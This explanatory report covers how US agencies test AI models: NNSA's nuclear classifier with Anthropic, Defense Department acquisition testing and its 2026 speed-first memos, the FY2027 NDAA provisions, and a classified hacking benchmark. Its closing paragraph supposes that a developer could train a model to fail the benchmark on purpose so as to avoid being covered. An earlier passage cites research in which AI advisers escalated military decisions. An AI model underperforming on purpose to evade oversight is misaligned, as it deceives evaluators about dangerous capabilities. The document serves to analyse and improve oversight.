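The sharpest criticism, reported in Wired's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (Gault, 2025), came from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group. Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, considers Anthropic's promise both a magic trick and "security theater." As the AI Now Institute summarizes her argument, a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is moot.

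Her argument is strongest against the idea that Claude might repeat a classified document, and less convincing if a model can work out something sensitive from public material. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* recalls that John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. A language model has read far more physics than he had, and it might make some of the same inferences.

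The Phillips case also gives skeptics a reason to think the danger is small. He designed a weapon without a chatbot, but he did not have a bomb. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which no chatbot can supply. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) explains that "safeguards" in the nuclear field are measures to deter the spread of weapons by detecting the misuse of nuclear material or technology early. Anthropic uses the same word for its filters on conversations, which do much less to stop a weapon builder than controlling the material does.

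NNSA spent a year on red teaming and then helped with a filter, which suggests that its specialists took the risk seriously. But an agency responsible for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons might want an inexpensive filter even if it thought the risk was tiny. A measure of uplift, like the one Los Alamos attempted in biology, would be better evidence of the risk, but Anthropic's public account doesn't include one.

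More recent evidence shows that hostile users do use commercial models for weapons work. *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an Anthropic report from September on people who misused Claude despite its safeguards, including for missile development. Missiles are not nuclear weapons, and engineers can find much of what they need in ordinary aerospace literature. Still, the report makes it harder to argue that people with weapons programs would not use a chatbot.

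### How much of the test has to be secret?

US law makes it risky for a company to investigate this question by itself. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons can be "born secret," which means it is classified from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never seen a government document. The government classified Phillips's paper and made it illegal to distribute. If Anthropic's engineers pushed Claude to produce the best design it could, they might create a document they had no right to share.

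Secrecy also protects the grading. The internet contains many claims about nuclear weapons, some of them wrong, and a weapon builder would benefit from knowing which to believe. If NNSA published Claude's graded answers, it would show everyone which claims are true. Even the questions alone could show a reader which problems are worth solving.

These arguments justify hiding only the questions, answers and marks. Without revealing any weapons physics, NNSA could state how many specialists took part, how long they spent, which versions of Claude they tested and whether Anthropic had removed the model's ordinary safeguards. The classifier project shows that some of NNSA's knowledge remains useful at a lower classification level.

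Anthropic is much more open about biology, another field where details can be dangerous, than about nuclear risk. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives the model's scores on two long virology tasks and the thresholds that would cause concern. The card has only one paragraph on nuclear risk, and it gives no result. According to the card, NNSA shares "only high-level metrics and guidance" with Anthropic, so the company does not have the details to publish.

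Deciding whether to publish an overall verdict is harder. If NNSA announced that a model gave real help with a nuclear weapon, it would be telling weapon builders which model to use. It could wait until the developer had fixed the problem, as security researchers often do with software flaws. That would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer could not recall the copies. The classifier would not work for such a model either, because someone running a downloaded copy could leave it off.

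People with clearances could check the work without making it public. A second weapons laboratory could repeat part of the test, as Livermore can for a Los Alamos warhead, and report whether it reached the same conclusion. The public would still have to trust the government, but it would no longer depend on one team's judgment.

### Who announced the success

The detection and false-alarm figures come from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in looking responsible. Anthropic says NNSA checked the labels on the test prompts, but that is a narrower task than confirming the company's statement that the classifier works well on real conversations. In the 2024 Axios report, NNSA official Wendin Smith explained why her agency was suited to such evaluations but gave no results.

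Six days after announcing the classifier, Anthropic (2025) introduced an advisory council of 11 former senators and senior officials, including former Energy Department leaders, to help it find national security uses for AI and deepen its partnerships with government. The department later became a major customer. Under a multi-year agreement outlined in *Working with the US Department of Energy to unlock the next era*, Claude could be used at all 17 national laboratories for research that includes nuclear technology. The department therefore has an interest in a classifier that rarely interrupts legitimate nuclear work, which could conflict with NNSA's interest in catching every dangerous request.

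None of these ties shows that anyone altered a result, and Anthropic's own disclosures count in its favor. It published the classifier's misses and described the false alarms about the Middle East, which outsiders could not easily have discovered. Its September 2026 report on misuse was also unflattering to its safeguards. But a company that reports results honestly can still choose which ones to publish.

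Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose founders include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. If another developer eventually built its own classifier from NNSA's indicators and tested it on new prompts, comparing the two sets of scores would show how much the result depended on Anthropic's choices, which could be a better check than any statement from Anthropic.

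### Newer models

The partnership continued after the pilot. In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said it ran no nuclear or radiological tests of its own and relied on its partnership with NNSA. It repeated this for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. Neither statement confirms that NNSA tested the model before release. CAISI's pre-release testing of Opus 4.5 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, so the government had another possible route to a nuclear evaluation besides NNSA.

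In 2026 nuclear risk became less prominent in Anthropic's safety documents. The weapons thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, now name only chemical and biological weapons. Earlier system cards had applied a single threshold that also covered nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic's October summaries of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 (2026) cover chemical and biological risks but mention no test for nuclear risk.

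This does not prove that the testing ended, because NNSA could evaluate a model without Anthropic mentioning it. Anthropic had also long prioritized the risk of biological weapons because it thought their consequences could be the largest. The president's ban does not appear to have been the cause, since the company adopted the new framework on February 24, 2026, three days before the ban.

### The dispute of 2026

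PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reported that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and that Defense Secretary Hegseth was designating the company a supply chain risk, which could prevent military vendors from working with it. The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic of the designation the following week, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

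NNSA's pause on work with Anthropic's AI may have stopped its evaluations of Claude, although the dispute was not about them. Salem reported that agencies had six months to phase out the technology. Once the court blocked the ban, NNSA could have resumed any evaluations it had stopped. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly whether the pause covered the evaluations or, if it did, whether they have resumed.

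Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, cited an unnamed official in reporting in June that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had used its Mythos model to look for weaknesses in highly secure government computers. The exercise tested the government's defenses rather than Claude's knowledge of weapons. It shows that the dispute did not end all secret work with the company, but it is not evidence that NNSA's work continued.

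Anthropic could keep running the classifier without NNSA's help, since it built the classifier and controls the traffic. But it would have much more trouble updating the list of indicators or learning whether a new model had crossed a threshold that only NNSA can see. A ban on federal use of Claude would also be an odd reason to stop the tests, because the public can still use the model and the government needs to know how it could help someone build a weapon. In April 2026, while the ban was in court, Anthropic described its new Claude Mythos Preview as "significantly more capable" than the best model in its latest risk report.

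## How the Defense Department tests the AI it buys and fields

The Defense Department usually tests AI because it plans to use it, whereas NNSA tested Claude to find out what other people might do with it. The department built its testing process around weapons that take years to develop and change slowly, but since January 2026 its leaders have wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release.

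### Five stages from purchase to use

If the Army buys a surveillance drone with an AI model that picks out armored vehicles in video, two Department of Defense documents from December 2024 set most of the rules for testing it under realistic conditions. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* covers systems of every kind, and *DoD Manual 5000.101* adds procedures for AI.

| Stage | Who tests | Who pays | Evidence | Who can stop the drone |
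|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's tests | The company | The company, or the Army through the contract | Accuracy on the company's own video | The program manager, by refusing delivery |
| Developmental testing | Government and contractor testers working for the program office | The program | Whether the drone meets its technical requirements | The program manager, or the official who approves each phase |
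| Operational testing | The Army's operational test agency | The Army | Whether trained soldiers can do their mission with the drone | The official who approves each phase |
| Outside review | The operational testing office, with analysts from IDA | The office | A separate report to the defense secretary and Congress | The office can block a test by rejecting the plan, and a major weapon cannot enter full production without its report |
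| Monitoring after fielding | The program office and its testers | The program | Error rates and incidents in real use | The program manager or a commander, by going back to an older version |

The instruction directs government testers to use as much of the company's data as they can, which saves money. A formal scoring process determines which data are good enough. To check the company's figures, testers need the training data, the model and the settings used in training, and the AI manual directs them to get that access written into the contract. A defense firm that built the drone's model for the Army might agree, but a commercial developer would probably refuse to give that access to its main product.

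Developmental testing is meant to find faults while they are still cheap to fix. The program manager wants to know about them but also has a schedule to keep. The office of the under secretary for research and engineering must approve the developmental testing strategy for the largest programs under its oversight, and only gives advice on others.

In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the drone, with jamming, cyberattacks and bad weather where those are likely in a war. A US government organization must run the test, so an FFRDC can design it or analyze the data but cannot take the place of the government test agency. That agency is part of the Army, which is also the buyer, but it does not work for the program manager.

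The operational testing office reviews only the programs on its oversight list. It can add a program because of its cost, strong interest from Congress or the department, or its great importance in combat. Once the drone is on the list, the Army may not start an operational test until the office approves the plan, and may not change the plan during the test without the office's agreement. But the office cannot veto the drone itself. The official who approves each phase must consider the office's report but can go ahead even if it is bad.

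### Keeping test data from the developer

The AI manual separates four sets of data to keep a model from passing by memorizing the questions. The developer trains the model on a training set and tunes it with a validation set. Developers and government testers share a test set so that both measure the finished model in the same way. The government also keeps an independent test set, which shares no items with the others and which the developer never sees.

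For the drone, the independent set should include vehicles under snow or camouflage nets, some faulty images, and types of terrain missing from the training video. According to the manual, the set should also grow over time. This is one of the better protections in the department's rules.

The program manager appoints a "trusted agent" who helps the test agency choose and maintain the independent data set. This is a weak point because, although the agent may be scrupulous, the office that wants the drone has picked someone who helps decide what data it is tested on.

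### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the Army wants to be 95 percent confident that the model mistakes a civilian truck for an armored vehicle less than 1 percent of the time. Each trial is one pass over one truck. The formula behind the upper bound on false alarms for Anthropic's nuclear classifier also gives $n$, the number of independent trials the Army needs without a failure:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

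The testers need 299 trials without a failure. If they want to allow for some failures, they have to plan a longer test from the start.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

Even a model with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of passing this test by getting through 299 trials without a failure. After a failed test, the program office would be tempted to make a small change and try again, which makes a later pass weak evidence if nobody counts the attempts. A model with a true failure rate of 1 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing once, but a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in 10 tries. Readers of a report of 299 clean trials therefore need to know how many earlier tests the program ran.

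The trials also have to be independent. A video of one truck contains thousands of frames, but a model that gets one frame right will probably get the next one right, so the video is closer to one trial than to thousands.

The result holds only for the conditions that the testers sampled. Trials in a summer desert reveal little about performance in a winter forest. To get the same assurance for each of 10 kinds of terrain, the Army would need 2,990 trial flights. The Army can at least list the kinds of terrain, but nobody can list everything that three million people might type into a chatbot, and a small change in wording may change the answer.

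### What an update does to the evidence

If the company sends a new version of the model, the 299 clean trials describe only the old one. The new version may be better on average and still fail on something the old one handled, such as trucks seen from directly above. Strictly speaking, the Army would need 299 new clean trials for each update. With an update every month, that is 3,588 trials a year.

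Testers can avoid much of that work by recording the drone's video and running each new version on the recordings. If the company has never seen them, 299 clean results are as strong evidence for the new version as they were for the old one. This costs very little, but the company learns something each time the Army tells it which recordings its model got wrong, so the recordings gradually stop being an independent test. Testers also can't learn from recordings how soldiers will react to a version that behaves differently.

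Under the department's rules, testers must recheck data they have already accepted if later software changes may have affected it. The program manager, together with the testers, must decide in advance what will trigger a new round of testing, such as a new mission or a certain amount of "drift" (a gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes). An update that falls below the trigger goes to the troops without a new round of testing. The fielded system should let its operators return to an earlier version.

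Updates can come fast. When the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) flew AI pilots in a modified F-16 called the X-62A, its teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, most of them in 2023. The pace will probably rise as AI writes more of the code. New Pentagon guidance on AI-assisted software development took effect on September 8, 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

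### Testing the operator as well as the model

The drone's accuracy also depends on the person watching the screen. A soldier who trusts it too much will accept a false detection, while one who trusts it too little will check everything by hand and lose the time the drone was supposed to save. The AI manual tells testers to measure whether users can predict what the system will do and whether they notice when it does something odd.

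Researchers at IDA, one of two department-sponsored centers that have worked on this problem, developed a nine-question survey called the Trust of Automated Systems Test and tried it on military and civilian volunteers. The answers fell into two groups, one about how well people thought they understood a system and the other about how well they thought it performed. Testers can give the survey to soldiers before and after an update. Because it measures opinion, testers also need the drone's actual error rate to tell whether the soldiers' trust is justified.

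In 2023, the Software Engineering Institute and the under secretary for research and engineering set up a center to study "calibrated trust," which means that an operator relies on a system when it is likely to be right and overrides it when it is likely to be wrong. The institute has also worked with the Army on MLTE, a process and software tool for testing machine-learning models. The process calls for the people who will use a model to agree on what it must do before anyone measures its performance.

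### The department's guidance and tools

In 2025, the Department of Defense published two guidebooks on developmental testing, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February and a companion on autonomous systems in September. A guidebook gives a program office good methods, but the office can usually ignore advice that doesn't suit its schedule.

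The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's use of AI, issues its own advice on testing and pays for shared software. Its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability is a set of tools, most of them for models that interpret images. Lincoln Laboratory wrote one of the central pieces, a standard way for models, data and test programs to connect. With it, the Army could run one tool, which adds fog or blur to images, on two competing companies' drones without rewriting it for each. The software is public, so a company or a critic can use the same tools, but they would not have the Army's private video, which matters more for the result than the tools do.

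### Two evaluations and what they found

The best-known evaluation by one of these centers is the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020. DARPA paid for them, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulated arena and ran the contest. AI pilots from eight teams fought one another in simulated F-16s, using only guns. The winning AI, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot in all five rounds.

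Five wins in a row establish little about how often the AI would beat the pilot. By the method used for the drone, an AI with a 45 percent chance of losing each round would still win five in a row about 5 percent of the time. The rounds were also not independent, because the human pilot changed tactics as he went along. The simulation gave the AI perfect information about its opponent's position, which a real aircraft would not have. The trials were good evidence that AI could fly a simulated dogfight at a high level, and DARPA used them as a step toward the X-62A flights rather than as proof that an AI pilot was ready for combat.

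The laboratory had little reason to favor any of the eight teams, and the public could watch the final rounds. Such openness is unusual in defense testing, and it was possible partly because nobody was about to buy the winning entry.

In January 2025 the CDAO announced the results of a red-teaming exercise on chatbots for military medicine, which the nonprofit Humane Intelligence had run for it. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts compared three language models on two possible uses, summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice. They reported more than 800 potential weaknesses and biases.

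Clinicians were a good choice of testers because they know what a dangerous summary looks like. But the count of 800 findings is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the participants made or how many findings described the same fault. The announcement gave no error rate for any of the three models, so a military hospital could not use it to choose among them. The findings are more useful for building a benchmark, which testers could then run on every new version.

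### How a chatbot gets around the stages

Commercial language models are now a large part of the department's AI. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). It then opened the GenAI.mil platform to millions of service members, civilian employees and contractors. In May 2026 it made agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks.

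The stages in the Army's drone program fit such a model badly. The 2024 version of the Pentagon's AI manual does not cover generative AI, which writes text and makes images, or reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that trained Heron's AI pilot. The Pentagon promises in the manual to update it once test methods for these kinds of AI mature. Excluding them is honest, because a procedure written for image recognition would give false assurance about a chatbot, but it means the manual does not cover the type of AI that the department has distributed most widely.

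The general instruction still covers systems and services that the department buys through its normal acquisition process, and the operational testing office could put a chatbot on its list. That would conflict with the new timetable, because the office normally receives a test plan at least 30 calendar days before the test. If the program sent its plan on the day the developer released the model, the test would begin on about the day the model was supposed to be in use. The office and the program can agree on a shorter period.

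Software on a military network needs an authorization to operate, which is a security approval from a responsible official. The approval covers whether the software could leak data or let in an attacker, but not whether an AI model summarizes an intelligence report correctly.

GenAI.mil also offers models for general use, whereas the Army bought the drone for one job, so its testers know what to test. One officer can draft a memo with a model on GenAI.mil while another uses it to compare plans for an attack. No program covers the second use, so nobody has a budget to test it. Vincent cites research in which AI models advising on military decisions tended toward rapid escalation when time was short. An officer on GenAI.mil would have no obvious way to learn whether the current version of a model does the same.

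### The January 2026 memos

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy memo for the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The memo makes speed the main goal (Department of War, 2026). It requires the CDAO to arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes the ability to do so "a primary procurement criterion." A company that wanted longer to test its model on military tasks could therefore lose business to competitors.

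The memo lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers the department must eliminate, along with obstacles to data sharing and hiring. It creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech that month, quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department was "blowing up these barriers" and would now treat them as "operational risks."

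The board can't waive the law that requires realistic testing of major weapons. It could probably waive most of the AI manual, including the rule that keeps the independent test set away from the developer, because much of the manual is department policy. The manual lets the operational testing office approve exceptions for systems on its list, and the memo does not settle whether the board or the office would prevail if they disagreed.

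Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He did not define alignment. In AI it usually means that a system does what its operators intend, and if he meant that, he was telling the department to accept some unintended behavior in order to move faster. In a Pentagon memo, the word could also mean agreement among offices.

There is a serious argument for this. A model that spends 18 months in testing is out of date when it arrives, and the newer model that replaces it may make fewer mistakes. In the meantime, an enemy may be using better AI. The memo still calls for testing, through constant experiments in the field with feedback from users in days, and asks the CDAO to set criteria for doing these experiments well. For a tool that drafts routine letters, this is probably a better test than a long formal one.

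Relying on users to find errors works much less well when the errors are rare and serious. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 5,000 uses, most users will never see one, and some who do will not recognize it. The memo also makes usage one of the main measures of success, alongside effect on the mission, and ties future funding to both. People may use a chatbot every day because it is quick, whether or not it is accurate. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide to the three memos of that month, notes that deployment-speed figures for the leading projects go to the under secretary for research and engineering every month, but the memo does not require a monthly report on error rates.

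The strategy does call for one new kind of test, benchmarks for "model objectivity," which the CDAO had 90 days to write. Hegseth wanted them to exclude models with what he considered ideological tuning. The department buying the models therefore also defines objectivity, writes the test and decides which companies pass.

Another of the January memos put six organizations under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, DefenseScoop reported. They include the CDAO and the Test Resource Management Center, which looks after the department's test ranges. Michael's office also publishes the guidebooks on developmental testing and runs the Barrier Removal Board. He is now responsible for getting AI into use quickly, for much of the advice and equipment for testing it, and for waiving the rules that slow it down. This may well remove some pointless delays. It also means that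 developmental testers who find problems with a favored model work in the same chain of command as the people promoting it, although the operational testing office remains separate.

### The defense bill for fiscal 2027

Congress took up several of these questions in its annual defense bill. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains text that a subcommittee released in May 2026. Three sections directly concern AI testing.

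**Rapid deployment.** Section 1512 would turn the 30-day goal into law for "enterprise" platforms such as GenAI.mil, which serve many parts of the department. It would not cover the Army's drone, because it excludes platforms for a single program or mission. The CDAO would set up standard security tests, including adversarial ones, and keep a register of each model's versions and performance. The register would be an improvement, because nobody can match a test result to a model without knowing which version was tested.

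The 30 days are an objective rather than a deadline, and the process must comply with all applicable law, policy and guidance on testing. But if the AI manual still leaves out generative AI, a chatbot can comply with it without any operational test. The CDAO would also have to report to Congress each year on its progress toward the 30-day objective, but section 1512 does not require it to report how well the models worked.

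**Incident reporting.** Section 1501 would create a single department-wide program for reporting AI failures. It would cover harm, serious loss of performance, systems operating outside their approved limits, and near misses. For example, if a drone marked a school bus as an armored vehicle and a soldier caught the mistake in time, the unit would still have to report it. For the most serious problems, the department would have to write a plan to fix the system and check that the fix was in place before using the system again.

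Contractors at any level could report problems, and the department could not punish them for a report made in good faith. This would help an analyst at an FFRDC, whose existing whistleblower protection is poorly suited to reports of weak testing. The section forbids retaliation by the department, but it does not mention the analyst's employer. The department would send Congress an unclassified report every year from 2027 to 2031, with the number of incidents and the main trends. Those reports could give outsiders their first regular count of military AI failures, although a high number might only mean that people had become more willing to report.

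**Advice on the use of force.** Section 1513 would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and on AI that helps people choose targets or plan attacks. Testing would have to be stricter for more dangerous missions. This section comes closest to covering the officer who compares attack plans on GenAI.mil, because it applies based on a system's purpose, regardless of the kind of model inside. It would also require procedures for rapidly fielding a system after its software or model changes, which the department could satisfy with either a strict retest or a very light one.

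The bill's test and evaluation "repository" would be a directory of places where the department can run tests, so it would not replace the database of test results that IDA manages.

The House committee approved the bill in early June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate committee had approved another. A new text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (House of Representatives, 2026), followed on December 8. It keeps the repository and adds a section on an alternative test pathway for some programs. Another section, on the operational testing office, covers the "availability of annual reports," which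 may be a response to the removal of the office's public reports that summer. Congress had not enacted any of this by December 8, and the three AI sections could differ from the May wording or be dropped before a final vote.

In the fall of 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a separate bill that would require companies to report too, if their AI deals with the department are worth $100 million or more. Vincent reports that they would have to disclose national security incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours, and material weaknesses or worrying behavior within seven days. Every 90 days, they would have to certify that what they had told the Pentagon was still accurate. These reports would give testers information they can't easily get themselves, but would depend on companies recognizing and admitting their own problems.

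### Should the buyer test its own purchase?

The department has good reasons to do its own testing. Its soldiers know how an enemy hides a vehicle, and a commercial tester would have to ask them. It owns the ranges, the secret data and the equipment that the drone must work with. It can order a whole unit to take part, and it can start without negotiating a contract. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that a system's technical measures may not match its performance in operations. That favors a tester who can try the drone with real soldiers.

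Defense Department buyers have less reason than most buyers to find out whether a product works, because the soldiers who would have to fight with a bad drone are mostly not the people who bought it. But a program manager's superiors can see every month whether the program is on schedule. Under the January strategy, the pressure to stay on schedule starts with the secretary.

The service's test agency is already outside the program office, and the operational testing office is outside the service and reports to Congress. Defenders can fairly say that this separates the tester from the buyer for the drone, if it is expensive or important enough to get on the oversight list. That defense is much weaker for GenAI.mil and for small purchases such as the Navy's engine model. The office's staff also told GAO that, since the 2025 cuts, some of them have had to oversee programs outside their expertise.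 AI makes that problem worse, because a specialist in aircraft survivability can't quickly learn to judge whether a test set is independent of the training data.

In 2023, GAO found that the department had no department-wide guidance for buying AI. The manual and the two guidebooks have since provided much of the missing guidance on testing, but they are weakest on commercial language models, which the department has bought fastest.

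Speed and independence conflict less than the argument over the memos implies. CNAS recommends adapting safety rules for tests of uncrewed systems, because a crash does not kill a pilot. The Army could then fly more trials of its drone in less time without giving the program manager any more control over the result. Running a new model on stored questions or video takes hours. Building a good independent test set takes longer, but the department can do that before the next model exists.

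A sponsored center such as Lincoln Laboratory or the Applied Physics Laboratory could keep the Army's private test video, run each new version of the system on it, and send the scores to both the operational testing office and the program manager. That would prevent the program from secretly retrying until it passed. The center would still depend on the department for money, but it would have a record of every attempt. To report falsely, it would have to hide a score, which is harder to excuse than softening the wording of a report.

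## Secret benchmarks and withheld results under the 2026 executive order

While the Pentagon sped up its use of commercial models, CAISI expanded its testing of them. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST. The agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

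CAISI had little obligation to tell the public what it found. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that no statute sets out the center's responsibilities. CAISI could therefore publish its findings only as long as its superiors allowed it.

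### What the order set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Most of it concerns defending computer networks, but Section 3 deals with testing. It gave agencies 60 days to create a secret benchmark and a voluntary program for developers. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The benchmark measures how well AI models can hack. Three departments are in charge of it: the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They must consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department, which acts through NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

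Section 3 does not mention FFRDCs or the Energy Department, though the lead agencies may coordinate with others "as appropriate." A presidential memorandum signed three days later directs the energy secretary, the NSA and others to work with industry on the security of advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this work could include joint testing, so the national laboratories may still have a role.

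Under the order, a model with strong enough hacking skills becomes a "covered frontier model." The order leaves the decision to the NSA's director, who must first consult the National Cyber Director, CISA and others. The phrase "such a determination" could mean setting the threshold, deciding which models cross it, or both. In the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's response, *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Rosen and O'Brien take it to mean the decision on each model.

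Under the voluntary program, a developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners," such as an electric utility that wants to find security flaws in its network. The government helps choose these partners.

If a developer plans to give a covered model to utilities on October 1 and to the public on November 1, the government could get it as early as September 1. But 30 days is a maximum, so the developer could instead hand the model over on September 28 and leave the testers three days. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the institute, warns that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach conclusions in the time companies gave them.

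The order expressly rules out any mandatory license or clearance for new models, but developers still have reasons besides goodwill to cooperate. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days that summer. A company that saw this happen might not feel entirely free to decline.

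The benchmark is also limited to hacking. Bearman wants it to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as AI that speeds up AI research. His colleague Joe O'Brien wants it to include models that companies keep for internal use, since developers often deploy their most capable models internally long before releasing them.

### What the public has learned since

Within days of the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on leading models. Gizmodo reported that CAISI was expected to keep testing internally and working with other agencies. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the sources as multiple people familiar with the matter.

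Later events support the report. Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing, and in November ABC News carried an Associated Press story that it was still not publishing. It is less clear who gave the instruction and why. The national laboratories help CAISI through the TRAINS task force, so the public also lost one of the likelier ways to learn what the laboratories found about commercial models.

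Some of the government's testing is still disclosed. In July NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Scale AI was also able to publish its scores for DualChem, the chemistry test from its partnership with CAISI.

On August 3 the White House said the voluntary framework was finished, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It was still unpublished five weeks later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. During those five weeks, the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not name the companies taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access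 to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August. It also wanted to know which companies were participating and what legal authority the government was relying on, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It sued on September 1, and two weeks later the government produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the framework as "very partly" revealed.

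On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release anything more, withholding all 60 pages of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes an index of the records, which lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models," dated July 31. The office cited the exemptions for classified information, information protected by another statute, and privileged internal communications.

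The refusal goes further than the order, which classifies only the benchmarking process and does not require the framework to be secret. If officials have already given the framework to companies, it is also hard to see how all seven pages could be internal. Some passages may quote classified parts of the benchmark, but the office says it cannot separate out a single passage for release.

CAISI's position was uncertain by November. It had no permanent director, and two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others thought the move could bring the center more prominence and money.

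### What secrecy does to a test

Secrecy has three main benefits for a test of hacking ability. It keeps dangerous details, such as a working attack on a common kind of router, away from people who would use them. It keeps the tasks out of developers' training data. It also lets testers draw on intelligence, for example by copying a foreign hacking group's methods without revealing that the NSA has been watching the group. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but accepts that a classified benchmark prevents adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

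Secrecy may also make testers more candid, because they have less reason to soften a report they know will never be made public. The laboratory directors' assessments of the nuclear stockpile are classified, and at least some have contained open disagreement.

The price is that nobody outside can repeat the test, and mistakes last longer. Suppose the benchmark has 50 hacking tasks and a model is covered if it completes 85 percent of them. Because of a fault in the simulated network, six of the tasks are impossible. A model that completes 40 tasks scores 80 percent and falls below the threshold. On the 44 tasks that work, its score is

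$$\frac{40}{44} \approx 91\ \text{percent},$$

so it should have been covered. If the benchmark were public, researchers all over the world would run it, and someone would probably notice that no model ever solved those six tasks. With a secret benchmark, the few people who built it have to find the fault themselves.

A secret result is also easy to misuse. A developer could tell customers that its model had "completed the government's security review." That sounds like approval, but the review covers only hacking, may have lasted three days, and may have found that the model was dangerous. A customer who cannot read the report has no way to find out. Officials could also cite an unpublished finding against a company they disliked.

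If an FFRDC ran the NSA's benchmark, the public could not examine the tasks or the scores and would have to rely on the center's independence alone.

### Which parts need to be secret

The government can classify a test's tasks, its threshold, its results or the fact that it took place. Each needs a separate decision, because most of the benefit of secrecy comes from hiding the tasks.

| What is secret | Does it guard dangerous details? | Does it protect the test from training? | Does it protect intelligence? |
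|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold | Rarely | A little, by making it harder to aim just below the line | Only if the threshold reveals what defenders can stop |
| Results | For a time, until the developer fixes the problem | No | Sometimes, if they include scores for each task |
| Existence of the test | No | No | Rarely, for example if the NSA obtained a foreign model covertly |

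Testers usually keep questions private to stop developers from inflating their scores. On the NSA's benchmark, a developer may instead prefer a low score, because being covered could delay a model's release. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to fail them while keeping its other hacking skills.

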